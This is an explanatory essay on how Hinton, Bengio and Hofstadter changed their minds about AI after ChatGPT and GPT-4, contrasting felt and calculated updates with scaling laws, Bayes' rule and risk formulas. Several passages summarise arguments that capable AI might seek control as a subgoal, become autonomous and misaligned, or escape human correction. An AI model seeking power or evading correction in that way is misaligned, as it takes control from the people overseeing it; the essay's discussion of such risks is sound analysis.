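# Felt and calculated updates after firsthand exposure to new AI systems

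## Two ways of changing one's mind about AI

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next), in March 2023. Over the following months, several prominent researchers said publicly that they had changed their minds about AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks these systems use, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They often described a visceral reaction as well as an argument.

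In an essay written soon after GPT-4 came out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that when a company releases a new system and people try it, many who had not worried about an AI catastrophe begin to worry. That is easy to understand in someone who did not expect the system to be so good. It is harder to understand in someone who had followed the field, knew that language models were improving fairly steadily, and would have predicted something like GPT-4, because that person apparently learned little from the release.

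### The two releases and the trend behind them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so quietly that many of its employees did not notice. According to an account Willison (2023) posted on his blog, some of those who did notice placed bets on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

OpenAI (2022) offered ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense. OpenAI had fine-tuned it (trained it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers) from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had already finished training in early 2022. So a good part of what struck people that winter was probably the conversational form and free access, rather than a sudden jump in the technology.

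GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, but its rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, stayed below the 5th percentile. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Fortune (2023), said the difference between the two models was subtle in casual conversation and appeared once a task was complex enough. How impressive GPT-4 seemed therefore depended a good deal on what a person asked it to do.

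Anyone who read the research literature had reason to expect improvement of roughly this kind by 2020. In January of that year Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss fell along smooth curves as the researchers increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training text or the computing power. When data and training time are not the bottleneck, the curve for a model with N parameters is

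L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling buys a reduction of about 5%. Some of these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the researchers expected larger models to keep improving. They added two cautions. They had no solid theory of why the curves took this shape, and a smooth fall in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

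GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, extended the test to 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern admitted having thought that the curves had started to bend and being surprised that they had not. The essay also quotes Hinton's joke that extrapolating from GPT-3 suggests the answer to life, the universe and everything is "just 4.398 trillion parameters" (two to the power of 42). So Hinton, one of the people who changed their minds in 2023, had seen the trend well before then.

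Some people went further and extrapolated from benchmark scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post written by the forum user Lanrian between GPT-3 and GPT-4, fitted benchmark accuracy against loss for eight models of increasing size, then used the scaling laws to project the result forward. GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend in the smaller models predicted, and because the trend was steady, a sudden stop looked less likely. Near-perfect scores on those benchmarks seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more computing power, which would have cost around a billion dollars at the prices of the time. Lanrian called all of this tentative, and thought that even a model with such scores would probably be much worse than people at many important tasks.

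Others expected much less from the same curves. *larger language models may disappoint you* granted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but predicted that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. People could disagree about this because the scaling laws forecast loss, and nobody had a reliable way to infer a model's abilities from its loss. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4. Using training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, its engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss, and from somewhat larger runs they predicted its pass rate on part of a set of programming problems. They could not predict other abilities. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where earlier models had done worse as they grew.

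So a person who knew the trend in 2020 could be fairly sure that later models would have lower loss, reasonably sure that they would score better on tests, and quite unsure what a model with those scores would be like to use. That person still had something to learn in 2023, though it is hard to say how much.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and an update is a change of credence after new evidence or new thought. The standard rule for updating on evidence is Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out in several forms, of which the most convenient here uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

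odds of H after E = odds of H before E × [P(E if H) / P(E if not H)]

The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A factor of 1 leaves the credence unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each give 20% to the claim that human-level AI will arrive within twenty years. One has never heard of scaling laws. She thinks the chance of a chatbot passing the bar exam by 2023 was 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The news that one has passed therefore gives her a Bayes factor of 3, which moves her odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and her credence to about 43%. The other has read Kaplan and colleagues and expected such a chatbot either way, with a 90% chance if the claim is true and 75% if it is false. His Bayes factor is 1.2, and his credence rises to about 23%. Both do the arithmetic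 correctly, but the same news raises her credence by twenty-three percentage points and his by three.

A surprising observation should change someone's estimate only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. If the chatbot had been a one-in-a-hundred event under both, the factor would be 1 and nobody's estimate should change, however surprised they were. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. A doctor can look up how often a test comes back positive in people with and without a disease, but nobody has comparable data on how often such chatbots appear in worlds that are or are not on course for human-level AI, so two careful people can put quite different numbers into the formula.

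### Felt and calculated updates

A calculated update is a change of credence that a person derives from how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. A felt update is a change of conviction that an encounter with a system produces before the person has worked out what the encounter shows, if they ever do. The definitions cover only how the change comes about, so a felt update can match what the calculation would have given, and a calculated update can be wrong because it rests on foolish likelihoods.

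A person can make a felt and a calculated update at the same time, and the two can differ in size. Carlsmith said of the models of early 2023 that his explicit beliefs "weren't, and should not have been, very surprised", while his gut feelings changed a good deal. The reverse also happens. Someone who worked through the scaling-law paper in January 2020 might have shortened their AI timelines by ten years and felt nothing.

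The reception of GPT-3 suggests that felt and calculated updates can differ widely across a whole field. By Gwern's account, researchers showed remarkably little interest in the paper, and some public notice came only after OpenAI gave limited access and people could experiment with the model live. Gwern leaned towards the view that the standard benchmarks missed much of what GPT-3 could do and that its samples gave a better idea of it. If so, hands-on use supplied evidence that the paper's tables lacked, and some of the felt update belonged in the calculation. Alternatively, use may only have made vivid what the paper's graphs already showed, in which case the graphs should have been enough to move a careful reader.

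### When it arrives and how dangerous it would be

"More worried about AI" can mean at least two things, and a formula separates them. For any given date,

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI arrives by that date) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

The formula omits a term for AI catastrophes that happen without human-level AI, on the assumption that it is negligible. The first factor comes from a person's timeline, a probability distribution over when human-level AI will arrive. The second factor, the conditional risk, depends heavily on alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make a capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It also depends on how much care developers take and what happens when they fail.

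A model that writes better essays than expected is direct evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, but judging whether such an AI would do what its makers want requires separate evidence. Similarly, a patient might learn that an operation will take place next month, when it might never have happened at all. The patient may reasonably be more frightened, since the chance of dying in surgery this year has gone up, but has no new reason to think the operation itself is more dangerous.

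Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) supplies real numbers for this. It estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six figures:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The 65% is the timeline factor, Carlsmith's probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by 2070. The other five factors are conditional on it and multiply to about 8%, which is the conditional risk if such AI arrives by then. If someone with these numbers uses GPT-4 and raises the timeline factor from 65% to 90%, the total risk rises from about 5% to about 7%. Even certainty about the timeline would raise it only to about 8%. Someone who starts from these numbers and comes away from a new model at 30% must also have raised the conditional risk, perhaps without noticing.

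The timeline can also shift a lot without changing the total much. If someone moves the likely arrival from the 2050s to the 2030s, the probability of arrival by 2070 barely changes, but the danger is now twenty years closer and may feel much larger.

The two factors are connected. Sooner arrival leaves less time for safety research and for governments to prepare, which could raise the conditional risk. But that conclusion needs a separate argument about how quickly such work goes and how much of it has to wait for more advanced systems. A sudden feeling of alarm while using a new system isn't clearly about one factor or the other, so a researcher who reports being "more worried" may have changed their estimate of either.

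### Three meanings of "too large"

Critics might say that a person who changed their mind about AI in 2023 updated too much, but this complaint is ambiguous. An imaginary researcher, for example, might have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% in 2022 and at 30% after using GPT-4 for a month.

Her credences might be inconsistent with her earlier ones. Suppose that in 2022 she would have given an 80% chance that a system about this good would appear by the following spring, and that meeting any such system would have raised her credence to 30%. Then her credence in 2022 should have been at least 0.8 × 30%, or 24%, because under the rule known as conservation of expected evidence, today's credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. The rule shows that her numbers don't fit together but not which of them is wrong, and the error may have been the 2%.

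Her update might instead be out of proportion to the evidence. Moving from odds of 2:98 to 30:70 takes a Bayes factor of 21. To justify that by GPT-4 alone, she would have to hold that what she saw was 21 times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. That is hard to believe, because an impressive chatbot could easily exist in either world. But she could reply that confidence should match a person's total evidence, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to many philosophers in the Bayesian tradition. If she had ignored the scaling laws and the arguments about alignment for years, and GPT-4 finally made her take them in, then her 30% should be judged against all of that evidence, not just her month of chatting.

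Or she might turn out to be wrong in hindsight. That depends on events, and may not reflect how well she reasoned. Timelines are easier to check, because once a predicted date passes, we can see whether the systems exist. A 30% risk conditional on someone building human-level AI is much harder to check. If nobody builds it, the estimate is never tested, and if somebody does and all goes well, she had given that outcome a 70% chance.

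## What Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter changed their minds about

Hinton and Hofstadter explained their changes of mind mostly in interviews, and Bengio in two long posts on his website. All three described their earlier beliefs from memory, after giving them up, and people rarely put exact percentages on their beliefs. Still, their accounts show roughly what each believed before, what he saw, and which part of his worry changed.

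The three did not change their minds independently, though. Hofstadter mentioned an interview with Hinton when he explained his own alarm, and Bengio credited Hinton with one of his main arguments.

### The joke that PaLM explained

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, partly so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The same month, he told another reporter that it was now "more likely to be five to 20" years.

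Hinton spoke more loosely elsewhere, telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). "Whether" probably overstates the change. Robinson had interviewed him earlier for the University of Toronto in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, and if the headline is a fair summary, Hinton said then that AI would eventually surpass the human brain but that getting jokes could take time. So he seems to have accepted for years that it would happen, and to have changed his mind about how soon.

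Hinton's test for AI was whether it could explain why a joke was funny, and for years he had told people that this was a long way off. Then, a few months before he left Google, he made up a joke and asked the company's language model PaLM to explain it, which it did clearly. "That shocked me," he told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator. Fortune (2024) reported that the episode drove him to warn about AI.

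The word "shocked" suggests a felt update. But Hinton had named the test beforehand and predicted that machines would fail it for a long time, so the result was evidence against his old timeline whether or not it shocked him. It is less clear how strong that evidence was. He couldn't remember the joke afterwards, so nobody else can judge how good PaLM's explanation was. It was also a single success on one task. Perhaps explaining jokes is easier for a language model than he had supposed, which would make it a poor test.

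PaLM was also far simpler than a brain, and Hinton had believed that software would need something like a brain's complexity to become much more capable. He reasoned that if a network of that size could already explain jokes, larger ones might overtake people within years. In a profile of Hinton, TIME estimated that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections, roughly the number in a human brain, in less than five years at the current rate of growth.

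### Why digital networks might be better than brains

Hinton had another reason, more to do with hardware than with jokes. He explained it on 25 May 2023 in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) gives his reasoning step by step.

An ordinary digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so any two machines that run the same program must carry out exactly the same computation. This requires precise manufacturing and a lot of electricity. A machine that learns what to do wouldn't need to compute identically to other machines. It could use low-power analog circuits, which represent numbers by continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip. The brain is a machine of this kind and runs on about 30 watts.

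The drawback of this saving is that such a machine learns connection strengths that suit only its own circuits, so nobody can copy them to a second machine, and they disappear when the hardware fails. Hinton called this kind of computation mortal. The machine's knowledge can outlast its hardware only if another machine learns to imitate its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher, and Hinton described education as "a slow and painful process".

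Digital networks can share what they learn directly. Suppose that k copies of a network start with the same connection strengths, or weights, w. Each copy reads different text and works out the change to its weights, Δ, that this text calls for. All of them then apply the average change:

w_new = w + (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k) / k

The copies are identical again, and each has learned from all k texts although it read only one. Hinton told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that one could do this with 10,000 copies. Two people cannot share learning this way because their brains are wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would not work in the other's brain.

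Bengio, who took up this argument from Hinton's lecture, put the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that speed, it would take about 13,000 years to read out a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because most of those bits are not separate pieces of knowledge. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, reading those out would take 13 years.

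The last part of Hinton's argument is that backpropagation, the method by which digital networks learn, scales much better than any learning procedure found for analog hardware. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Hinton later told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in a conversation whose transcript The Singju Post published, that nobody knows how a brain gets the equivalent information about its own connections.

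Hinton saw the models themselves as a sign of the method's power. They have far fewer connections than a brain, but he told an audience in May that they hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Brown reported the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The abstract from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ends with his conclusion that big digital networks probably acquire knowledge much more effectively than brains do and might soon be far more intelligent than people. He thought such an intelligence uses too much energy to have evolved, so people had to build it.

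One objection is that people learn from far less data. Hinton answered it in October 2023 on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He said that earlier comparisons set an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a great deal, against a network that starts from nothing, and that the gap is much smaller when the undergraduate and a trained large model are given a new task. His comparison is fair for learning a new task, but the model needed an enormous amount of text to reach that starting point.

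There is also a large gap between acquiring knowledge and being more intelligent. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher on the same panel, agreed that machines can pass on what they learn in batches of parameters and people cannot. But he said that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at thinking up an experiment and interpreting the result. The copies also share what they learn only during training. The GPT-4 that millions of people used in 2023 did not learn from conversations as they happened, so one user's conversation did not teach the other copies anything.

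### How much came from using a model

Hinton told the story in different ways. He told Lazarus that the joke shocked him and that he then concluded this might be a much better form of intelligence. At a University of Toronto event later in the year, he mentioned both the joke and the sharing of knowledge. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* linked his remark "That was the moment I realised that we were history" to the sharing, not to the joke, as its headline suggests.

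On the CBMM panel he left out the joke. He said he had an epiphany in the spring while thinking about analog computation and how to save energy, and that it overturned his 50-year belief that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. In another interview, quoted in a page of notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he attributed his change of mind to "the research I was doing at Google" on low-power analog language models.

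Hinton could have made almost all of the argument about copying without seeing a chatbot. Engineers could copy a digital network's weights exactly long before PaLM, and Hinton knew this better than nearly anyone. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told the same panel that he had realised four or five years earlier, when the scaling laws seemed to hold, that the best systems were moving away from the way brains work.

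But sharing is alarming only if the networks learn something worth sharing, since ten thousand copies of a bad network can share everything they learn and still be bad. The new models helped to support this premise, because a good explanation of a new joke is some evidence that networks do learn such things. So PaLM probably made Hinton take the capabilities seriously, and his work on analog hardware persuaded him that they might go well beyond human ones. Hinton did not separate the two influences this way himself, and people's memories of how they came to a belief are not very reliable.

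### What Hinton thought about control

Hinton told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and now thought there was a significant chance of it. He had no earlier estimate to raise, because he had thought the problem was too far off to worry about yet. Even in March 2023, he said only "It's not inconceivable" when CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

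When Lazarus pressed Hinton for a number in May, he offered 50% and called his reasoning "very sloppy". He said that if there are two possibilities and you understand very little about the situation, you should give each of them half. This rule ignores evidence. It would have given 50% both before and after PaLM, and a third if the future had been divided into three possibilities instead of two. So we can infer from the 50% that Hinton felt very uncertain, but not how much any model changed his view.

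His argument for the danger is that a useful AI system must be able to set itself subgoals, and getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any larger goal. The alignment problem is to give such a system goals that never lead it to try to take over, and, as he told WNYC Studios, "Nobody knows how to do that." He called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". He also told a reporter that he had expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had argued for years that AI was likely to kill everyone, to be crazy, but had decided after listening to him that he wasn't.

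PaLM's explanation of a joke is not evidence about whether machines will seek control. The hardware argument is relevant to the risk because, if digital intelligence is a better kind, machines may not stop near the human level. Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and evolution made mothers unable to bear the crying. A wider gap in intelligence raises the conditional risk because people would find it harder to correct a mistake, even if giving the machine good goals is no harder than before. In an interview excerpted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, Hinton said that perhaps people would manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, "But maybe not."

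### Bengio's new timeline

In his 2023 post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that his immediate reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. He found that in odd cases it produced incoherent text, which suggested to him that it was still a long way from the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2". He had spent years trying to bring this kind of reasoning to neural networks.

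Over the next month or two he grew increasingly impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language and were, at some statistical threshold, passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He had not expected this at all. Then GPT-4 came out and was visibly better at reasoning, although as far as he could tell its makers had kept the basic design and just used more computing power and longer training or better data.

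Bengio also had evidence that an ordinary user lacked. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might close the gap in system 2, or deliberate, reasoning. If scale had solved language, reasoning was the main thing missing, and his method might supply it, then human-level AI could not be far away. He had expected it in "decades to centuries" and now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

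Bengio described the same change with different numbers in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where his estimate moved from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, a range he called a 95% confidence interval. The FAQ is about superhuman intelligence, while the other post is about human-level AI. He may not have seen much difference between the two, because he thought, following Hinton, that a machine with the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people thanks to its digital hardware. The change was very large, since his old and new ranges meet only at 20 years. It was also largely reasoned, and he made it after trying to find evidence against it.

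### The argument that Bengio already knew

Bengio changed his mind about the danger of such systems in a different way. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of machines that pursue goals people didn't mean to give them. Bengio had read and evaluated it before publication. By his own account he understood the argument intellectually "but had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still believed that AI research was on a good course, provided that governments dealt with problems such as discrimination and autonomous weapons.

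He set Russell's argument aside because human-level AI seemed so distant that it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, and nobody could design safety mechanisms for a machine without knowing how it worked. His laboratory's own systems were also so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

By the spring of 2023, neither of these reasons held any longer. Bengio grew more concerned, signed the open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and started reading more about AI safety that winter and spring. It was only then that he reached what he called a critically important conclusion, that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

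People who worked on AI safety had been saying this for years. In his FAQ, Bengio replies to a sceptic who thinks a clever machine would simply understand our values. His answer relies on over a decade of research on alignment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and economics, and mentions Russell's book, a 1970 science-fiction film and the way corporations find loopholes in the law. All of this was available to him in 2019. ChatGPT made him return to an argument he had already read and mostly accepted, but it had not shown that machines were harder to control than Russell had said.

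Some of the change did depend on the new models. They gave him a working idea of what a superhuman AI might look like, a large generative network with added machinery for reasoning, which weakened the excuse that nobody could study the safety of an unknown design. His shorter timeline also left less time for safety research, but that would be true even if the problem were no harder than it seemed in 2019.

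The FAQ includes a poll that makes it easier to see which part of an estimate has moved. Bengio asks readers for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford (P_A); that, given this, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic (P_B); that, given the same, somebody will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (P_C); and that existing defences will protect us if either of these things happens (P_D). The risk is then approximately

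P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of the two bad things happens, if they are independent. If we use invented values of 50% for P_B, 50% for P_C and 60% for P_D, the part of the formula after P_A is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. Someone who raises P_A from 5% to 50% then raises the total from 1.5% to 15%, without changing their mind about alignment, misuse or defence. A change in timeline made little difference to the total over a period as long as Carlsmith's, which ran to 2070. Over ten years it can make a tenfold difference, so Bengio's new timeline alone could account for much of his alarm about the near future.

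The poll also covers misuse separately, another of his new worries. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and a malicious user could turn a harmless one to bad purposes by prompting it or by cheap further training. The program AutoGPT showed him how easily someone could also turn a chatbot into an agent able to act on the internet. The new systems did supply fresh evidence for this worry. But a model that obeys a malicious user is doing what that user wants, so this is a different problem from making a system pursue its developers' goals.

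Finally, Bengio changed his view of himself. He had begun to ask whether his life's work was doing good, and he wrote that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild. He suspected that people push such thoughts away because it is painful to see themselves as contributing to something destructive. That may explain why he neglected Russell's argument in 2019. This explanation doesn't make the argument any stronger, and Bengio acknowledged that his thinking in 2023 probably had its own biases.

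### Hofstadter's older fear

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about how a self can arise from lifeless parts. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview released at the end of June 2023, he told Kim that he had grown up with computers so rigid that a single typing error ruined a program. He saw artificial intelligence as the art of making rigid systems act as if they were fluid. He had no doubt that it was possible in principle, but he thought machines would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind, and he never imagined that they would surpass it.

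That belief had weakened in stages. About 20 years before the interview, some systems had given him pause. He listed IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov, programs beating the best Go players, translation improving, and later systems answering difficult questions and even writing poetry. When people asked him how soon machines would eclipse humanity, he was torn between five years, 20 years and having no idea. His timeline had clearly become much shorter, but he did not offer a forecast comparable to Bengio's.

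Hofstadter still noticed mistakes. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. But most of what such systems wrote was coherent, and he thought that when symbols track things in the world consistently over a long time, we have to start granting that they mean something. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking brings some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and didn't know how far down it the machines were.

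Hofstadter's view of people changed more deeply. He had once written that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with a much simpler architecture than a brain. Then he saw feedforward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, do things that seemed to require thought. (They do have a kind of loop, since each word a model produces becomes part of its next input.) Seeing this made him feel that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

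This conclusion doesn't follow automatically. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, he concluded that chess is more mechanical than he had realised. He could have concluded the same about writing essays. Language is harder to set aside as a special case than chess, because it covers nearly everything that people think about, but a program that produces similar output to a person's still doesn't necessarily have a similar mind.

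Hofstadter's terror was not new. In May 2014 he told about 20 Google engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." His former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell was in the room and described the meeting in a 2019 book. EMI, a program that composed music in the style of famous composers, had frightened him most. When he lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played the audience one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the music faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

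Hofstadter's fear had been building for at least a decade by 2023, but he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, so his change of mind looked sudden to readers who knew only his articles. His fear mostly baffled the engineers in 2014. Several of them expected human-level AI within 30 years, so a short timeline was not enough by itself to alarm them.

According to Mitchell, Hofstadter feared in 2014 that creativity and perhaps even consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce. If a small chip could trivialise minds such as Chopin's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". In 2023 he said it was conceivable that machines would destroy humanity, but that this was "not clear". He spoke at length about people becoming a very small phenomenon beside something they could understand no better than cockroaches understand us. He felt inferior and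 diminished, and said it almost seemed right that something better should eclipse such flawed creatures.

Proof that all future AI would reliably do what its developers intended would have relieved much of Hinton's and Bengio's worry, though not their worry about malicious users. It would probably have relieved little of Hofstadter's, because a perfectly obedient machine could still write better music than Chopin. He told Kim that a handover to more intelligent successors might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, which suggests that the speed troubled him as well as the result. But he did not discuss how hard alignment is in the interview, and it would be a mistake to count his distress as evidence about it.

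### Colleagues who did not move

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and knew the technology as well as they did. In January 2023 he told journalists that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". In June he called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous", the BBC reported. He expected machines to surpass people one day, but he thought researchers still lacked essential ideas and would need years, if not decades, to find them.

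LeCun and Bengio both thought that the new chatbots contained no great new idea. Bengio inferred that scale alone had achieved far more than he expected, so the rest of the gap might close quickly. LeCun inferred that the ideas missing before ChatGPT were still missing after it. Their disagreement was about what remained to be done, so the chatbots' performance could not settle it.

They also disagreed about the danger. LeCun said that people who expected AI to take over were projecting human nature onto machines, and that developers could simply not build a system they found unsafe. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, before anyone had built one. The comparison has some force against anyone who claims to know that alignment will fail, but less against Bengio, who agreed that nobody yet knew how to make such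 systems safe and concluded that developers should slow down until somebody did.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, dissented more mildly when she appeared with Hinton in Toronto. She had first become anxious about AI in 2018, after the scandal in which Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data for political advertising, so her concern predated the chatbots and was about something else. Information Age reported that she called Hinton's warnings of extinction "an interesting thought experiment" and that she trusted people's collective will. "If we do the right thing, we have a fighting chance," she said. She disagreed with him mainly about how society would respond, and PaLM's answer to a joke could hardly settle that question.

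The table sorts the positions that the three men and LeCun stated in 2023.

| Person | Timeline for human-level AI or beyond | Alignment difficulty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | From 30–50 years or longer to about 5–20 | Had ignored the problem; now said nobody knows how to solve it, on the strength of older arguments | Digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains |
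| Bengio | From "decades to centuries" to 5–20 years, with 90% confidence | Had understood the argument in 2019; took it to heart in 2023 after reading about safety | Misuse is cheap and easy; doubts about the value of his own work |
| Hofstadter | From hundreds of years to perhaps 5 or 20, with no firm estimate | Stated no view | Minds may be simpler than he thought, and people may lose their significance |
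| LeCun | No clear change: years, if not decades | No clear change: engineers can make AI safe, or not build it | Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate |

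## What people mean by "feeling the AGI"

People who work in AI have a stock phrase, "feeling the AGI", for changes of mind like those Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter described. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can do, but there is no agreed definition. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* mentions two that OpenAI alone has used. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. People who say they feel the AGI rarely specify which definition they mean.

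### From a chant to a product launch

The phrase seems to have come from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. The earliest report of it appears to be "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic in November 2023. Willison noted at the time that the article drew on Hao's research for a book. Later accounts agree that Sutskever led his colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" but differ on where. According to Tech Policy Press, he chanted around the office. An article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, quoted by Machine Learning Times, places the chants at team meetings and presents the story as hearsay.

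Sutskever took the idea literally. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", according to excerpts from Hao's book that Fortune (2025) reported. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, but said that entering the bunker would be optional. He already expected AGI and was not just reacting to an impressive demonstration. The chant was presumably meant to make his colleagues take the prospect as seriously as he did.

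Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later used the phrase to promote a model. In January 2025, teasers from OpenAI employees had set off rumours that the company had already built AGI. Altman denied it and told fans to cut their expectations "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported. Four weeks later, he wrote that GPT-4.5 was giving "high-taste testers" a stronger "feel the AGI" moment than he had expected, according to the technology site BGR. OpenAI released the model ten days later. Altman said it was the first AI that felt like talking to a thoughtful person, but according to Fortune (2025), the launch mainly showed how hard OpenAI was finding it to stay ahead.

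Altman's testers may have noticed something real. The blogger Zvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, found the available evaluations even less helpful than usual. He tentatively judged that the model had better taste and verbal intelligence, but he advised against using it for code or for problems that need a reasoning model. If he is right, people sensitive to writing quality might have noticed an improvement that the tests didn't measure. But Altman's wording made it awkward to disagree, because it implied that anyone who tried the model and felt nothing might lack taste.

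### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says "I'm feeling the AGI" may be judging what a model can do. A programmer who watches a model finish a week's work in an hour has learned something about the model that other people can check by giving it similar jobs and counting the successes.

The phrase can also mean that something the speaker already believed has begun to seem real. Carlsmith described this in 2023, when his gut feelings came to match beliefs he had held for some time. Whether such a person is right depends on the older arguments behind the belief. A vivid feeling doesn't make those arguments any better, and more tests of the model would do little to settle the question.

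Finally, people use the phrase to show which group they belong to. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote in a passage quoted by the technology critic Max Read that he had heard the question "are you feeling the AGI?" at parties twice in one month. A guest who answers yes may be thinking of a particular model, but he is also showing the other guests that he is among those who understand the significance of AGI.

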